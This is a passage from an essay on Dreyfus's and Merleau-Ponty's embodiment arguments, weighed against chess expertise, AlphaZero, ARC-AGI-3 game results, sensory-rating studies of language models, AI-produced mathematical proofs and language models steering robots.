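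Gobet's own theory adds larger patterns, called templates, which have fixed parts and slots for details that vary. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) presents a holistic grasp of the position as a prediction of both his theory and the Dreyfus brothers'. The main remaining disagreement is about search, or looking ahead through possible moves and replies.

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud while they chose a move, and all of them searched through possible moves. Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, protest that the Dreyfus brothers never denied this. The brothers had written that experts do not solve problems "when things are proceeding normally", and that a master who senses an opportunity puts "calculation in the service of intuition". The master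 follows a line of moves in her head, then judges the resulting position intuitively.

Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answers that, according to the same book, an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving". He adds that one of de Groot's positions was quite normal, since several players found it familiar, and that they searched in it too. Gobet is right that the book contradicts itself. Still, calculation in the service of intuition is a sensible description of expert chess. It is close to the view Gobet (2012) defends in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, that expertise combines intuitive thinking with deliberate search.

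Stuart Dreyfus also had a good reason not to generalise from chess. An imagined chess position is as complete as the one on the board, so a player can judge it the same way, whereas a nurse who imagines a patient's condition in an hour has to leave most things out.

### Thinking in the middle of the action

The philosopher Barbara Gail Montero thinks that experts deliberate even at great speed. In *How Fast Can You Think?*, she describes a small experiment in which four strong chess players thought aloud during games that gave each side one minute in total. They expected talking to slow them down too much, but they talked almost without stopping. One considered a move, worked out the reply, and rejected the move because it would lead to "a Leningrad-y thing", a type of opening he did not want. The players beat slightly weaker opponents and lost to slightly stronger ones, and all felt they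 had played at least as well as usual.

Montero's experiment has much the same weakness as the Kaplan test, since it had only four players and compared their results with rough expectations. Talking may also have prompted some of the players' thoughts. The two experiments are compatible, because Kaplan may have played well without much conscious analysis, while Montero's players did some without harming their play. Her result counts most clearly against the idea that conscious reasoning returns an expert to a lower stage of skill.

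Montero limits her claim to people who have practised for about ten years and are still trying to improve. She accepts that most of us tie our shoes without thinking. Merleau-Ponty's examples of habit, such as the woman with the feather in her hat, are mostly of this everyday kind, so Montero's argument does not apply to them.

John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, defended a different claim, that everything an adult human perceives and intentionally does involves concepts, whether or not she is deliberating. In 2005 Dreyfus attacked this as "the Myth of the Mental". According to *Mindedness, Mindlessness and First-Person Authority*, Dreyfus took McDowell to hold that all intelligibility is conceptual, and replied that we share many bodily skills with infants and animals that have no language.

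Suppose an expert driver slows down on the off-ramp and her passenger asks why. "We were going too fast for the bend," she says. McDowell holds that she already understood what she was doing in those terms while she did it, so she does not have to work out the reason afterwards. Dreyfus came to accept that McDowell was not describing a detached observer who applies general rules. But he still held that the driver must step back from driving to give a reason, and that the reason she gives is not what guided her when she slowed down.

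One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think, but missed easy ones when he did. McDowell replied that this shows how thought can do damage when it is separated from the action, not that thought was absent while the throws were going well. That is a fair reply, but McDowell's own view is hard to test. If being able to say "too fast for the bend" is enough to show that a concept guided a driver's foot, almost any skilled adult will confirm his view.

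Montero (2018), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues that Dreyfus and McDowell are both wrong about fast chess, because players do deliberate during it. The dispute between the two also matters for machines. Dreyfus compared bodily coping to the ground floor of a building and conceptual thought to the upper storeys. If he is right, a system that begins with language lacks the foundation that conceptual thought needs. If McDowell is right, concepts can be part of the skill itself, so it is less clear that a learner has to acquire them last.

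### A chess player without a body

In the 1996 essay that presents the five stages, Dreyfus also describes a bodiless chess player that learns on an imagined board. The player must perceive or imagine positions and act to change them, and what it learns must affect how later positions solicit it to respond.

On this account, "body" means little more than a loop in which the learner acts, sees the result and responds differently next time. The account leaves out arms, legs, fatigue and physical space. Dreyfus thinks this thin sense of "body" is the one that interests Merleau-Ponty. That reading concedes a lot to Merleau-Ponty's critics, and readers of *Phenomenology of Perception* might wonder why it omits the physical detail of his examples, such as the organist's feet on the pedals.

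Dreyfus's later essay on intelligence without representation repeats the five stages but leaves out Kaplan and the disembodied player. The last item on his list of what a bodiless network lacks also changes, from a tendency toward maximal grip in 1996 to an "emotional response to its failures and successes" in 2002. The new item fits the five stages well, because fear and elation are supposed to carry the learner past competence. It also makes the loop harder for a machine to reproduce, if responding emotionally means feeling something.

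### AlphaZero

For a long time, the best chess programs did not learn in this way. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching huge numbers of positions. Gobet and Chassy cite this as evidence against Dreyfus, who had argued that such programs could not reach expert level. Dreyfus was wrong about that, but we can learn little from the programs' success about how people play.

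AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017, is much closer to what Dreyfus had imagined. They gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice, and it learned by playing against itself:

1. A neural network takes in the position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move, along with an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
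2. A search follows the more promising moves a little way ahead and uses what it finds to produce better probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses a move using π, and continues until the game ends with an actual result *z*.
4. Training then adjusts the network's connections to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where the sum covers all the legal moves. (The full formula has another small term that keeps the connections from growing too strong.) The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when it gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. So the network gradually learns to see at a glance what it previously needed a search to find.

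AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing about 44 million games against itself. A person playing 20 games a day would need around 6,000 years to play that many. After this training, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program at the time, winning 155 and losing six.

AlphaZero easily meets the first two of Dreyfus's conditions, because it takes in positions and changes them. If we set feeling aside, it also meets the third, because its experience alters which moves stand out in the next position. It never passes through the novice stage, since nobody taught it rules of strategy. Its play combines a trained response with search, much as Stuart Dreyfus described. Both parts matter. In AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program for the game of Go, removing the search lowered the rating from 5,185 to 3,055.

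Mastering chess therefore does not require a human body, as Dreyfus had already conceded. A learner may not even need to go through the loop of acting and observing the results if another agent has done so. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million recorded games, with evaluations of the positions by the chess engine Stockfish. The network learned without playing, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people without any search. Like the simulated learner that imitated an expert's experiments, it learned from another agent's actions and their results.

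Chess is a convenient test for a learner without a body because the rules determine most of what Dreyfus thought a body had to determine. They define how positions can differ, which moves are possible and what counts as success. In a harder test, the learner would have to discover these things.

### Games that nobody explains

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, designed ARC-AGI-3 to do this. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 small computer games, which are new to the player. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

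Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking for longer does not lower the score. If a typical person completes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit of 1.15. A system that takes 100 actions where a typical person takes 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a system cannot make up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions on the others.

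The foundation says people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did. The figure for a typical person is the median among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who didn't.

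In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models failed. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth action that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should copy a picture in the corner by turning the container and then pouring. In another game, it cleared the first level while misinterpreting what a click did, then got stuck on the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for Breakout, in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball.

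Dreyfus had predicted this kind of mistake when he argued that a network without a body would generalise from the wrong resemblances. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that the trouble is more with seeing than with planning. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received the first level of the key-matching game as a table of numbers, it used more than 200 actions and failed. Given the same level as a picture, it needed between 12 and 24, while people need about ten. This was a single trial. Banwait's more useful result is that a program could reliably compute the shapes in 23 other games from the grid, but it guessed correctly what the objects were for at most half the time, so the player had to try an object to find out what it did.

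### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set-up and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are for the 55 games that ARC Prize reserves for testing commercial models.

The two set-ups differ in what the model carries from one move to the next. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers such a general-purpose setting fair as long as nobody built it for the test and every customer can use it.

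With its reasoning preserved and at the highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Other models soon did about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all in November 2026. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55 per cent, although it got 81.7 per cent on an earlier ARC test that shows the examples instead of making the player look for them. Learning how something works by acting on it seems to be a separate ability from spotting a pattern in examples.

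Astra's notes are terse. In a game with arms that extend and retract, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three moves in order. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the arms' colours. It also recorded which place on the screen operated each control. In another game it noted the turn, its position, the direction it faced, and that it was carrying nothing.

It does not seem to matter much whether a model writes its theory of the game as a program or in words. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared the two on the 25 public games. One version of the agent had to write a working simulation of each game and check it against earlier play. Another only had to keep a description in words, though it could still run small programs. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, both versions finished every level, and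 the second used 41 per cent fewer actions than people. These games are easier than the hidden ones, and they were released before the model, so they could have been in its training data.

### Skill, or the novice's method done fast

Astra's notes look like a novice's rules. They list features that someone could recognise without experience, such as coordinates and lengths, and they state what to do. Dreyfus would have said that beginners play this way, and that a machine only does it faster.

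This is partly right, but Dreyfus's novice gets her features and rules from an instructor. Astra had to discover them, which meant deciding what to try and which of the 4,096 cells mattered. None of the five stages describes this. The closest is competence, where the learner has to choose a plan without knowing whether it is right.

The comparison with people also needs care, because the people were beginners too. They played each game once, usually for less than ten minutes, and probably worked out the rules as they went. Dreyfus accepted that calculation describes beginners well, and experts in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests a kind of situation in which he expected explicit reasoning to work, so Astra's success does not refute what he said about experts. However, it refutes his claim that a network without a human-like body would almost certainly fail to pick out what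 is relevant to us, at least for games that people designed around shapes, objects and simple physics.

For Dreyfus, acquiring a skill means that practice changes how the learner responds, so that she no longer needs the rules. AlphaZero acquires skill in this way. Astra's network stays the same while it plays, so it would have to start again if someone deleted its notes and the record of the game, whereas a person who had played for a month could carry on without her notebook. Astra may still have learned during training how to find out how unfamiliar games work, which is a different skill.

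The notes may also misrepresent how Astra plays. They seem to come from the standard set-up, while the comparison with people's actions comes from the other one, where nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning. When ARC Prize set reasoning to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the fuller record, against 35.2 per cent with notes alone. Although Astra could still reason in its written replies, the result suggests that having the game's history available matters more than thinking longer about each move. The history may shape the model's next response directly, without the model first turning it into a rule. That would be closer to what Dreyfus meant by skill, though the skill would last only as long as the record.

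One could test this by having a model play hundreds of levels of one game, then deleting the rules it had written down and leaving only the record of moves and results. If it still played well, and responded to new positions without working out the rules again, it would have moved some way beyond the novice.

AlphaZero's move probabilities play part of the role of solicitation. They come from past play, favour certain moves before any search, and shift as soon as the position changes. GPT-5.5's mistake about Breakout also shows past experience affecting what a model tries to do, although in that case the experience misled it. Neither example gives any reason to think that the model feels drawn to a move. The nearest thing AlphaZero has to a chess player's sinking feeling after a loss is the score of −1 it receives for losing. That score does adjust its later responses, as Dreyfus said a painful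 loss should.

The games also have fixed, exact rules, so a correct note stays correct, and nothing moves until the player does. Most practical skills lack these advantages. A driver who paused to write down her speed on a wet off-ramp would run off the road before she finished.

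## Language models trained mainly on text

People have written a great deal about driving on wet roads, and a language model can learn from this writing without having driven. Dreyfus argued in 1996, and again in 2002, that no such learner could acquire our skills. Nobody built a network that could test his argument until years later.

### A prediction about how networks generalise

In steps, Dreyfus's argument is this:

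1. Any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways, so a set of examples never settles by itself which new cases belong with the old ones.
2. To learn human skills, a learner has to group situations as human beings do.
3. Human beings group them in roughly the same way because they have the same kind of brain, because their bodies lead them to meet the same kinds of thing early and often, and because the same things satisfy them.
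4. A network without a body like ours lacks these constraints.
5. It will therefore almost certainly group situations differently, and will not learn our skills.

Suppose someone trains a network to put a mug, a wine glass and a teacup in one class. The network might be grouping things that hold liquid or things that break when dropped, and its makers may not find out which until they test it on a plastic bucket and a light bulb. If it includes the light bulb and excludes the bucket, it may have been using a different class from ours all along, so Dreyfus would not call this a failure to generalise.

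Dreyfus's conclusion is a prediction that networks without bodies would look "hopelessly stupid" to us. The fourth step is the most doubtful. Dreyfus mentioned that when people train a network on examples, they decide the order of the examples, and that when a network learns by trial and error, a researcher defines success. He set these cases aside because he wanted to know what a network could learn by itself. A language model learns from examples that people wrote, mostly about things that mattered to them, and in its basic training it succeeds when it predicts the word that a person wrote next.

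### Rating a flower by its smell

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings by two models from OpenAI and two from Google. Seven of the rating scales cover qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six ask how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five ask how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. When the researchers asked a model the sensory and motor questions, it kept answering that it had no body, so they instead asked what "human beings" experience.

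*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the correlations for OpenAI's models. A correlation of 1 means the model and the average person put the words in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. On the seven general scales, the median was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for the newer GPT-4. On the sensory and motor scales, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. Both models exceeded 0.90 for pleasantness, but for actions of the foot and leg, GPT-3.5 reached only 0.38 and GPT-4 only 0.58.

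Because people also disagree with each other about such things, the researchers counted the scales on which each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
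| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The totals fall from 16 out of 28 to 4 out of 24 and then 2 out of 20, as Dreyfus would have expected. But GPT-4 accounts for every success on the sensory and motor scales, and in the earlier version these include touch and the use of the hand and arm. Although GPT-4 has no hands, it estimated how much people use theirs to experience things about as well as one person can predict another's answer.

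Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people's ratings connect with sight. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.27 to 0.76 on the visual scale, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on how easy a thing is to imagine. How strongly a scale is connected with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's two models, but only 26 per cent between Google's. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. However, the companies have published little about how the newer models differed from the older ones, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

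Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or understanding words for movement may depend on having moved. More or better text would help in the first case but not in the second. The main models they tested date from 2023, so testing newer ones can help decide between the explanations.

### What comes to mind unasked

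*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including touch, sound and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.87 expected between two groups of people. Larger models did better. Much of the gap between models and people has therefore closed when models are asked for ratings.

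The other task was to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensations and movements, inner states and emotions, social matters, and associations between words. They then compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for each word. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were no better. The models' answers also resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. A second experiment with different words produced almost the same gap.

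So the models can rate how much a word has to do with emotion, but emotion seldom comes up when they answer freely. Similarly, most of the blind participants in Connolly's experiment could name the colours of fruit but did not use colour to sort it. Among these studies, this is the best evidence for Dreyfus's view that the body affects what stands out before anyone asks. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two of Google's smaller models that track people's ratings on some scales better than the models' own answers do. When they artificially strengthened a feature connected with social life, the model listed more social properties, so it already had the information but was making little use of it.

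Part of the gap may come from training models to act as assistants, because versions without that training were moderately closer to people. Listing associations with "justice" is also very different from exercising a practical skill, so a model that mentions few feelings when asked about the word "grief" might still detect that a widow who writes about pension forms needs more than help with them.

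### Stones, hammers and tent pegs

The purpose of an object has more to do with know-how. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* uses the example of a hammer. A list of its parts does not explain what makes it a hammer, since one with a plastic handle would be a hammer too. People see it as a hammer because they have driven nails, passed hammers to each other and watched others use them.

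If you tell a language model that you have tent pegs and no mallet, it will suggest a flat stone or the heel of a boot, and it will probably advise against using a wine bottle. It learned this from the writing of people who have hammered in tent pegs, without having done so itself. If handling things were the only way to learn their uses, the model should be bad at suggesting them.

Picking the right stone from those lying around the tent is harder. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* reports that models that take images as well as text did badly on tests of spatial reasoning and of recognising what one can do in a scene. When shown a slightly rotated figure of a person made only of dots, one model called it a constellation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at such figures than its predecessor, though small rotations could still mislead it. These failures concern finding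 a use in what is in front of the camera, so they do not show that the models lack knowledge of what things are for.

### Two proofs

In *A mesterséges intelligencia nyelvi viselkedése*, a Hungarian article on the linguistic behaviour of AI, Golden (2025) recalls Dreyfus's broader claim from 1972 that even logical thinking must derive from the body. His reason was that the nervous system is built on systems for moving and sensing. Halák found a related claim in Merleau-Ponty's discussion of Schneider, that someone regrouping numbers is continuing what a moving body does.

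AI systems have since done mathematics that no human had managed. In October 2026, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

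A month later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with versions for Lean. This problem, open since the late 1970s, is about regrouping. Take a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Its determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each is a sum of more than two billion billion products (20 × 19 × … × 1). But the determinant stays the same when one subtracts a multiple of one row from another, so one can turn most of the table into zeros and find the answer in a few thousand steps. This method fails for the permanent, which such subtractions can change. The proofs establish that however one arranges the additions and multiplications, the number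 needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Schneider could not see that 5 + 4 − 4 needs no calculation, whereas the models proved that a whole class of such short cuts does not exist. They could not have copied the proofs, because nobody had found any before. If we judge mathematicians by whether they solve new problems correctly, a learner does not need a human body to become a mathematician.

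Dreyfus could have treated mathematics as he treated chess, since a mathematician who writes a line and considers what it makes possible is also acting and responding to the result. This would be reasonable, but it would abandon his 1972 claim unless "body" means only such a loop of action and response. Halák could say instead that the models produced correct proofs without insight. Lean's verification of the proofs would not refute him, because Lean checks only whether each step follows. But there are far too many possible steps to try them all, and it is hard to see how a model could find a proof among them without something that serves the same function as insight.

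### Inherited embodiment

None of this shows that mathematics could have arisen among creatures without bodies. The Kakeya problem is about turning a needle, which people do with their fingers, and the models learned mathematics from what mathematicians had written. A follower of Merleau-Ponty can reply that language models depend on the bodies of the people whose words they learned from.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give this reply a formal version. Floridi and his co-authors argue that language models do not solve the problem of grounding symbols but get round it, by using content that people have already connected with the world. For someone in a situation *h*, they write *P*human(*h*) for the claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and *P*AI(*h*) for the claims in the model's answer. The answer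 is sound if

*P*AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*human(*h*),

which means that it contains nothing such a person could not have concluded. People also have a direct route to the world through experience, and language models have none.

This makes human knowledge the limit of what a model can soundly say, and the two proofs challenge that limit. The models derived VP ≠ VNP from the mathematical literature, which no actual person had been able to do. The theorem counts as sound only if the ideal person can work out everything that follows from known mathematics, but someone who could do that would not be much like a person.

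Whether inheritance rescues the claim about the body depends on whether the claim concerns the community or the individual learner. Inheritance supports the claim that without creatures that act and perceive, nobody could have had bread, nails or words for them. Collins already thought that a community needs bodies in this way, even if an individual learner needs very little of one. But Dreyfus was talking about the learner, so for him inheritance is a concession, because it explains how a network could get from other people what he thought it had to get from its own body.

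Merleau-Ponty could still object that models inherit only part of what people know, because people can write down only what they are able to say. The skilled typists could not fill in a blank keyboard, and a model that had read only the flight instructors' lessons would have learned a rule that the instructors themselves did not follow. A model might learn more from writing than its authors intended, such as a pattern in thousands of accident reports that no pilot had noticed. But it cannot learn what skilled people do from their writing alone if they cannot say what they do and nothing they write bears any trace of it.

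### Speech that creates meaning and speech that reuses it

In *Phenomenology of Perception*, Merleau-Ponty distinguishes "speaking speech" (*parole parlante*) from "spoken speech" (*parole parlée*). Speaking speech creates a meaning in the act of expressing it. Golden's examples are a poet's innovations and a small child's first words. Spoken speech reuses meanings that earlier speakers left behind, as when someone says "pleased to meet you". Each depends on the other, because every stock phrase was once new and a poet must start from words people already know.

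Golden thinks language models can produce more than spoken speech. He borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a language as a system and individual acts of speaking. A trained model is like the system, he argues, except that it comes from the disorderly record of how people have really used words rather than from a tidy grammar and dictionary. When somebody talks with the model, possible meanings become actual ones. This no longer requires a body as a go-between, any more than reading a novel does. Meaning passes from perception into gesture, then into language, then into the machine, and from there into the conversation.

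The comparison with a novel makes it harder to credit the model with knowledge, because a reader finds meaning in a novel even though the book understands nothing. Golden says we should look for meaning at the end of the process, in the exchange with a person. His argument gives good reason to call a model's words meaningful, but it leaves open whether the model knows what it is talking about.

Golden also quotes a passage in which Merleau-Ponty says that every language teaches itself. A reader begins to follow a difficult philosopher by picking up his style before she understands his claims, which is a fair description of how a language model learns. But in the same passage Merleau-Ponty compares the reader to a newcomer in a foreign country, who learns words from how they fit into what people are doing and by joining in.

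The proofs of 2026 make the distinction harder to apply. They contain something that nobody had said before, expressed largely in terms that mathematicians already had. A child's first "milk" is new only to her. It counts as speaking speech because she comes to mean something by saying it, and nobody can tell from the word alone whether that has happened. The distinction is therefore not much use as a test for machines, although the proofs do show that a language model can do more than repeat what people have said.

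### Whether words must be tied to perception

*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* argues for such a tie with the example of a dinner guest who is asked, "Where is the salt?" If she understands the question, she takes it as a request. She knows where she is sitting, whether she can reach the salt, and how to pick it up and pass it. The paper adds that signals from inside the body differ in kind from pictures of the world, because an organism must keep its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits or die.

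Susan Stuart draws the stronger conclusion that language models cannot develop any real understanding, because it requires body and world to keep adapting to each other. She argues that fluent grammar misleads people into attributing understanding and intention to these models (summarised in Gouveia and Morujão, 2024, *Phenomenology and artificial intelligence*).

By contrast, Ningyu Xu, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues (2025) report that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without any contact with the world. The model's representations matched people's judgements and corresponded closely to patterns in their brain activity. The studies of people born blind partly support this view, since the participants had learned from talk what colours are for. However, they had other senses to help them, and a model trained only on text has none.

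The salt example shows that a speaker needs some link to *this* salt cellar to pass it, but not that she needs one to know what salt is, what people use it for, or that a question about it is usually a request. A language model can handle all of that in a story. Requiring perception therefore seems right for particular things but too strong for general knowledge, which a model can acquire from people who have perceived things. Stuart would deny that this is understanding. But if understanding by definition includes a felt adjustment between body and world, nothing a language model did could count as evidence of it, and the dispute is no longer about what such a model can learn.

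The point about hunger and temperature is more useful. A living body gives its owner a reason to care how things turn out, and so a standard of success. A language model does not get hungry, so it lacks this reason to care whether the bread it gives advice about turns out well.

### Advice on kneading dough

A woman making her first loaf asks a language model how to knead. It can generate instructions to push the dough away with the heel of her hand, fold it back, turn it, and repeat for about ten minutes. It can also describe the usual test, which is to stretch a small piece and see whether it becomes thin enough to let light through before it tears. It can predict that if she forgets the salt, the dough will rise faster and the bread will taste flat.

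The model can also correct mistakes. Suppose she writes that the dough is like porridge, and that she used 500 grams of flour and 400 of water where the recipe said 325. The water should weigh 65 per cent as much as the flour (325 ÷ 500), but hers weighs 80 per cent. To correct the ratio she needs about 615 grams of flour (400 ÷ 0.65), so she should add about 115. If she has no more flour, the model can explain how to stretch and fold a wet dough in the bowl. This is good advice, and it changes with the circumstances as long as she reports them.

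Now suppose that she measured correctly and writes only "it's still sticky". She may have stopped kneading after three minutes (*h*₁), or her flour may absorb less water than most (*h*₂), or the dough may be just right and she expects it to feel dry (*h*₃). Floridi and colleagues' framework has a rule for such cases. When several situations could lead to the same message, the only safe claims are those in

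*P*human(*h*₁) ∩ *P*human(*h*₂) ∩ *P*human(*h*₃),

which are the ones that hold in all three. "Add flour" is not among them, because it would spoil a dough that is already right. "Knead for a few more minutes, then stretch a piece" should do no harm in any of them. The model can also ask how long she has been kneading, which would narrow things down.

A language model cannot check whether someone who calls her dough "sticky" means what bakers mean by the word. Dreyfus said that no number of words could replace a few good examples when a driver is learning what a straining engine sounds like, and the same is largely true of learning how dough should feel. A photograph would show whether the dough holds its shape, but not how hard it clings to a finger.

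A language model is more fairly compared with a baker giving advice by text message than with one in the same kitchen. Neither the model nor the texting baker can feel the dough, so the only remaining difference is that she has felt dough before and the model never has. She may ask better questions as a result. Perhaps she moves her hands as she thinks and remembers that good dough sticks for a moment and then lets go, much as typists could say where a letter was on the keyboard once they had typed it. But if enough bakers have written about how good dough sticks, the model may ask the same questions.

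One could find out by having bakers and language models give beginners written advice, then asking other bakers to judge the beginners' loaves without knowing who gave the advice. If the loaves were equally good, the bakers' years of handling dough would have made no difference to their advice, though they could still knead the dough themselves and the models could not.

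## Language models given control of robots

The language model that advised the baker could not touch her dough, but engineers can now connect a similar model to a robot. Software sends the model pictures from the robot's cameras, and the model returns commands. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the model to a puppeteer. He writes that researchers expected this to work badly because the models responded too slowly, judged space poorly and understood too little about causes and physics. He thinks all three limitations are starting to disappear.

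Dreyfus would have had another reason to doubt that a language model could control a robot, since the model has never controlled that robot before. If a learner needs practice with a body, the model should fail even at simple jobs.

The first results seemed to support his view. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, published Butter-Bench, in which models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The tasks were parts of bringing someone butter in an office, such as working out which bag held it and noticing that the person had moved. The robot took simple commands, so the tasks required little fine movement from the models. Even so, the best model completed only 40 per cent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 per cent.

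Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, were more optimistic. Their model steered a small wheeled robot toward a toy penguin by choosing to advance, reverse or turn. The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials and knocked it over in two. In one run, the penguin went out of view after a long advance, and the model correctly inferred that it was to the left. The model then lost the penguin again and steered toward a different one across the room. The experiment gives little support to the view that the model understands physical space, because there were so few trials and no comparison with a simpler program. It does show that a model can start steering an unfamiliar body without practice if the commands are coarse enough.

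### From motor forces to a ready-made gait

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how coarse its commands are. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested twelve models, mostly on simulated robots, including a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, and an arm in a kitchen. The study also varied the method of control. At the finest level, a model set the force of each motor itself. It could also write a Python program to turn sensor readings into motor commands, or train a small network by trial and error. At the coarsest level, it gave instructions to an already trained controller.

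| What the model did | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set motor forces, wrote a program or trained a network | Humanoid | No model got it to stand up from the floor |
| Wrote a program | Four-legged robot | Several models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Moved the gripper step by step | Arm | Completed 0 to 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks |
| Steered a ready-made gait | Four-legged robot | Best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
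| Supervised a trained arm controller | Arm | Far better than moving the gripper directly |

Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second. A language model that responds without reasoning first produces one every two and a half to five seconds, which is about 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while the model produced each motor command, so that speed alone would not decide the result, but the humanoid still never got up.

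With a ready-made gait, the models could walk the four-legged robot to a target, but they had trouble keeping track of where it was. On a real robot, no model completed a single loop of the office corridors. One model saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot.

The arm controller, MolmoAct, is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On 40 familiar tasks, every language model did worse with MolmoAct than MolmoAct did alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study overall, did worse on these tasks than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview completed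 a significant share.

This fits Dreyfus's view that experts need to deliberate mainly when they meet something new. He was describing one person, though, and here the deliberation and the practised response come from separate networks.

### A humanoid with household jobs

Newer models have since tried a humanoid. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models control a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that Anthropic's researchers used, with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks are:

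- playing a melody on a toy piano, making a checkmating move on a chessboard, and adding a number on an abacus
- putting a box on a shelf, a dish in a dishwasher, and laundry in a washing machine
- fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper, and watering plants
- walking to a goal without moving a package

The models work by writing and running code. Before each task they get five practice attempts, each in a different scene, and may keep only the files they write. They then attempt the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details such as the melody.

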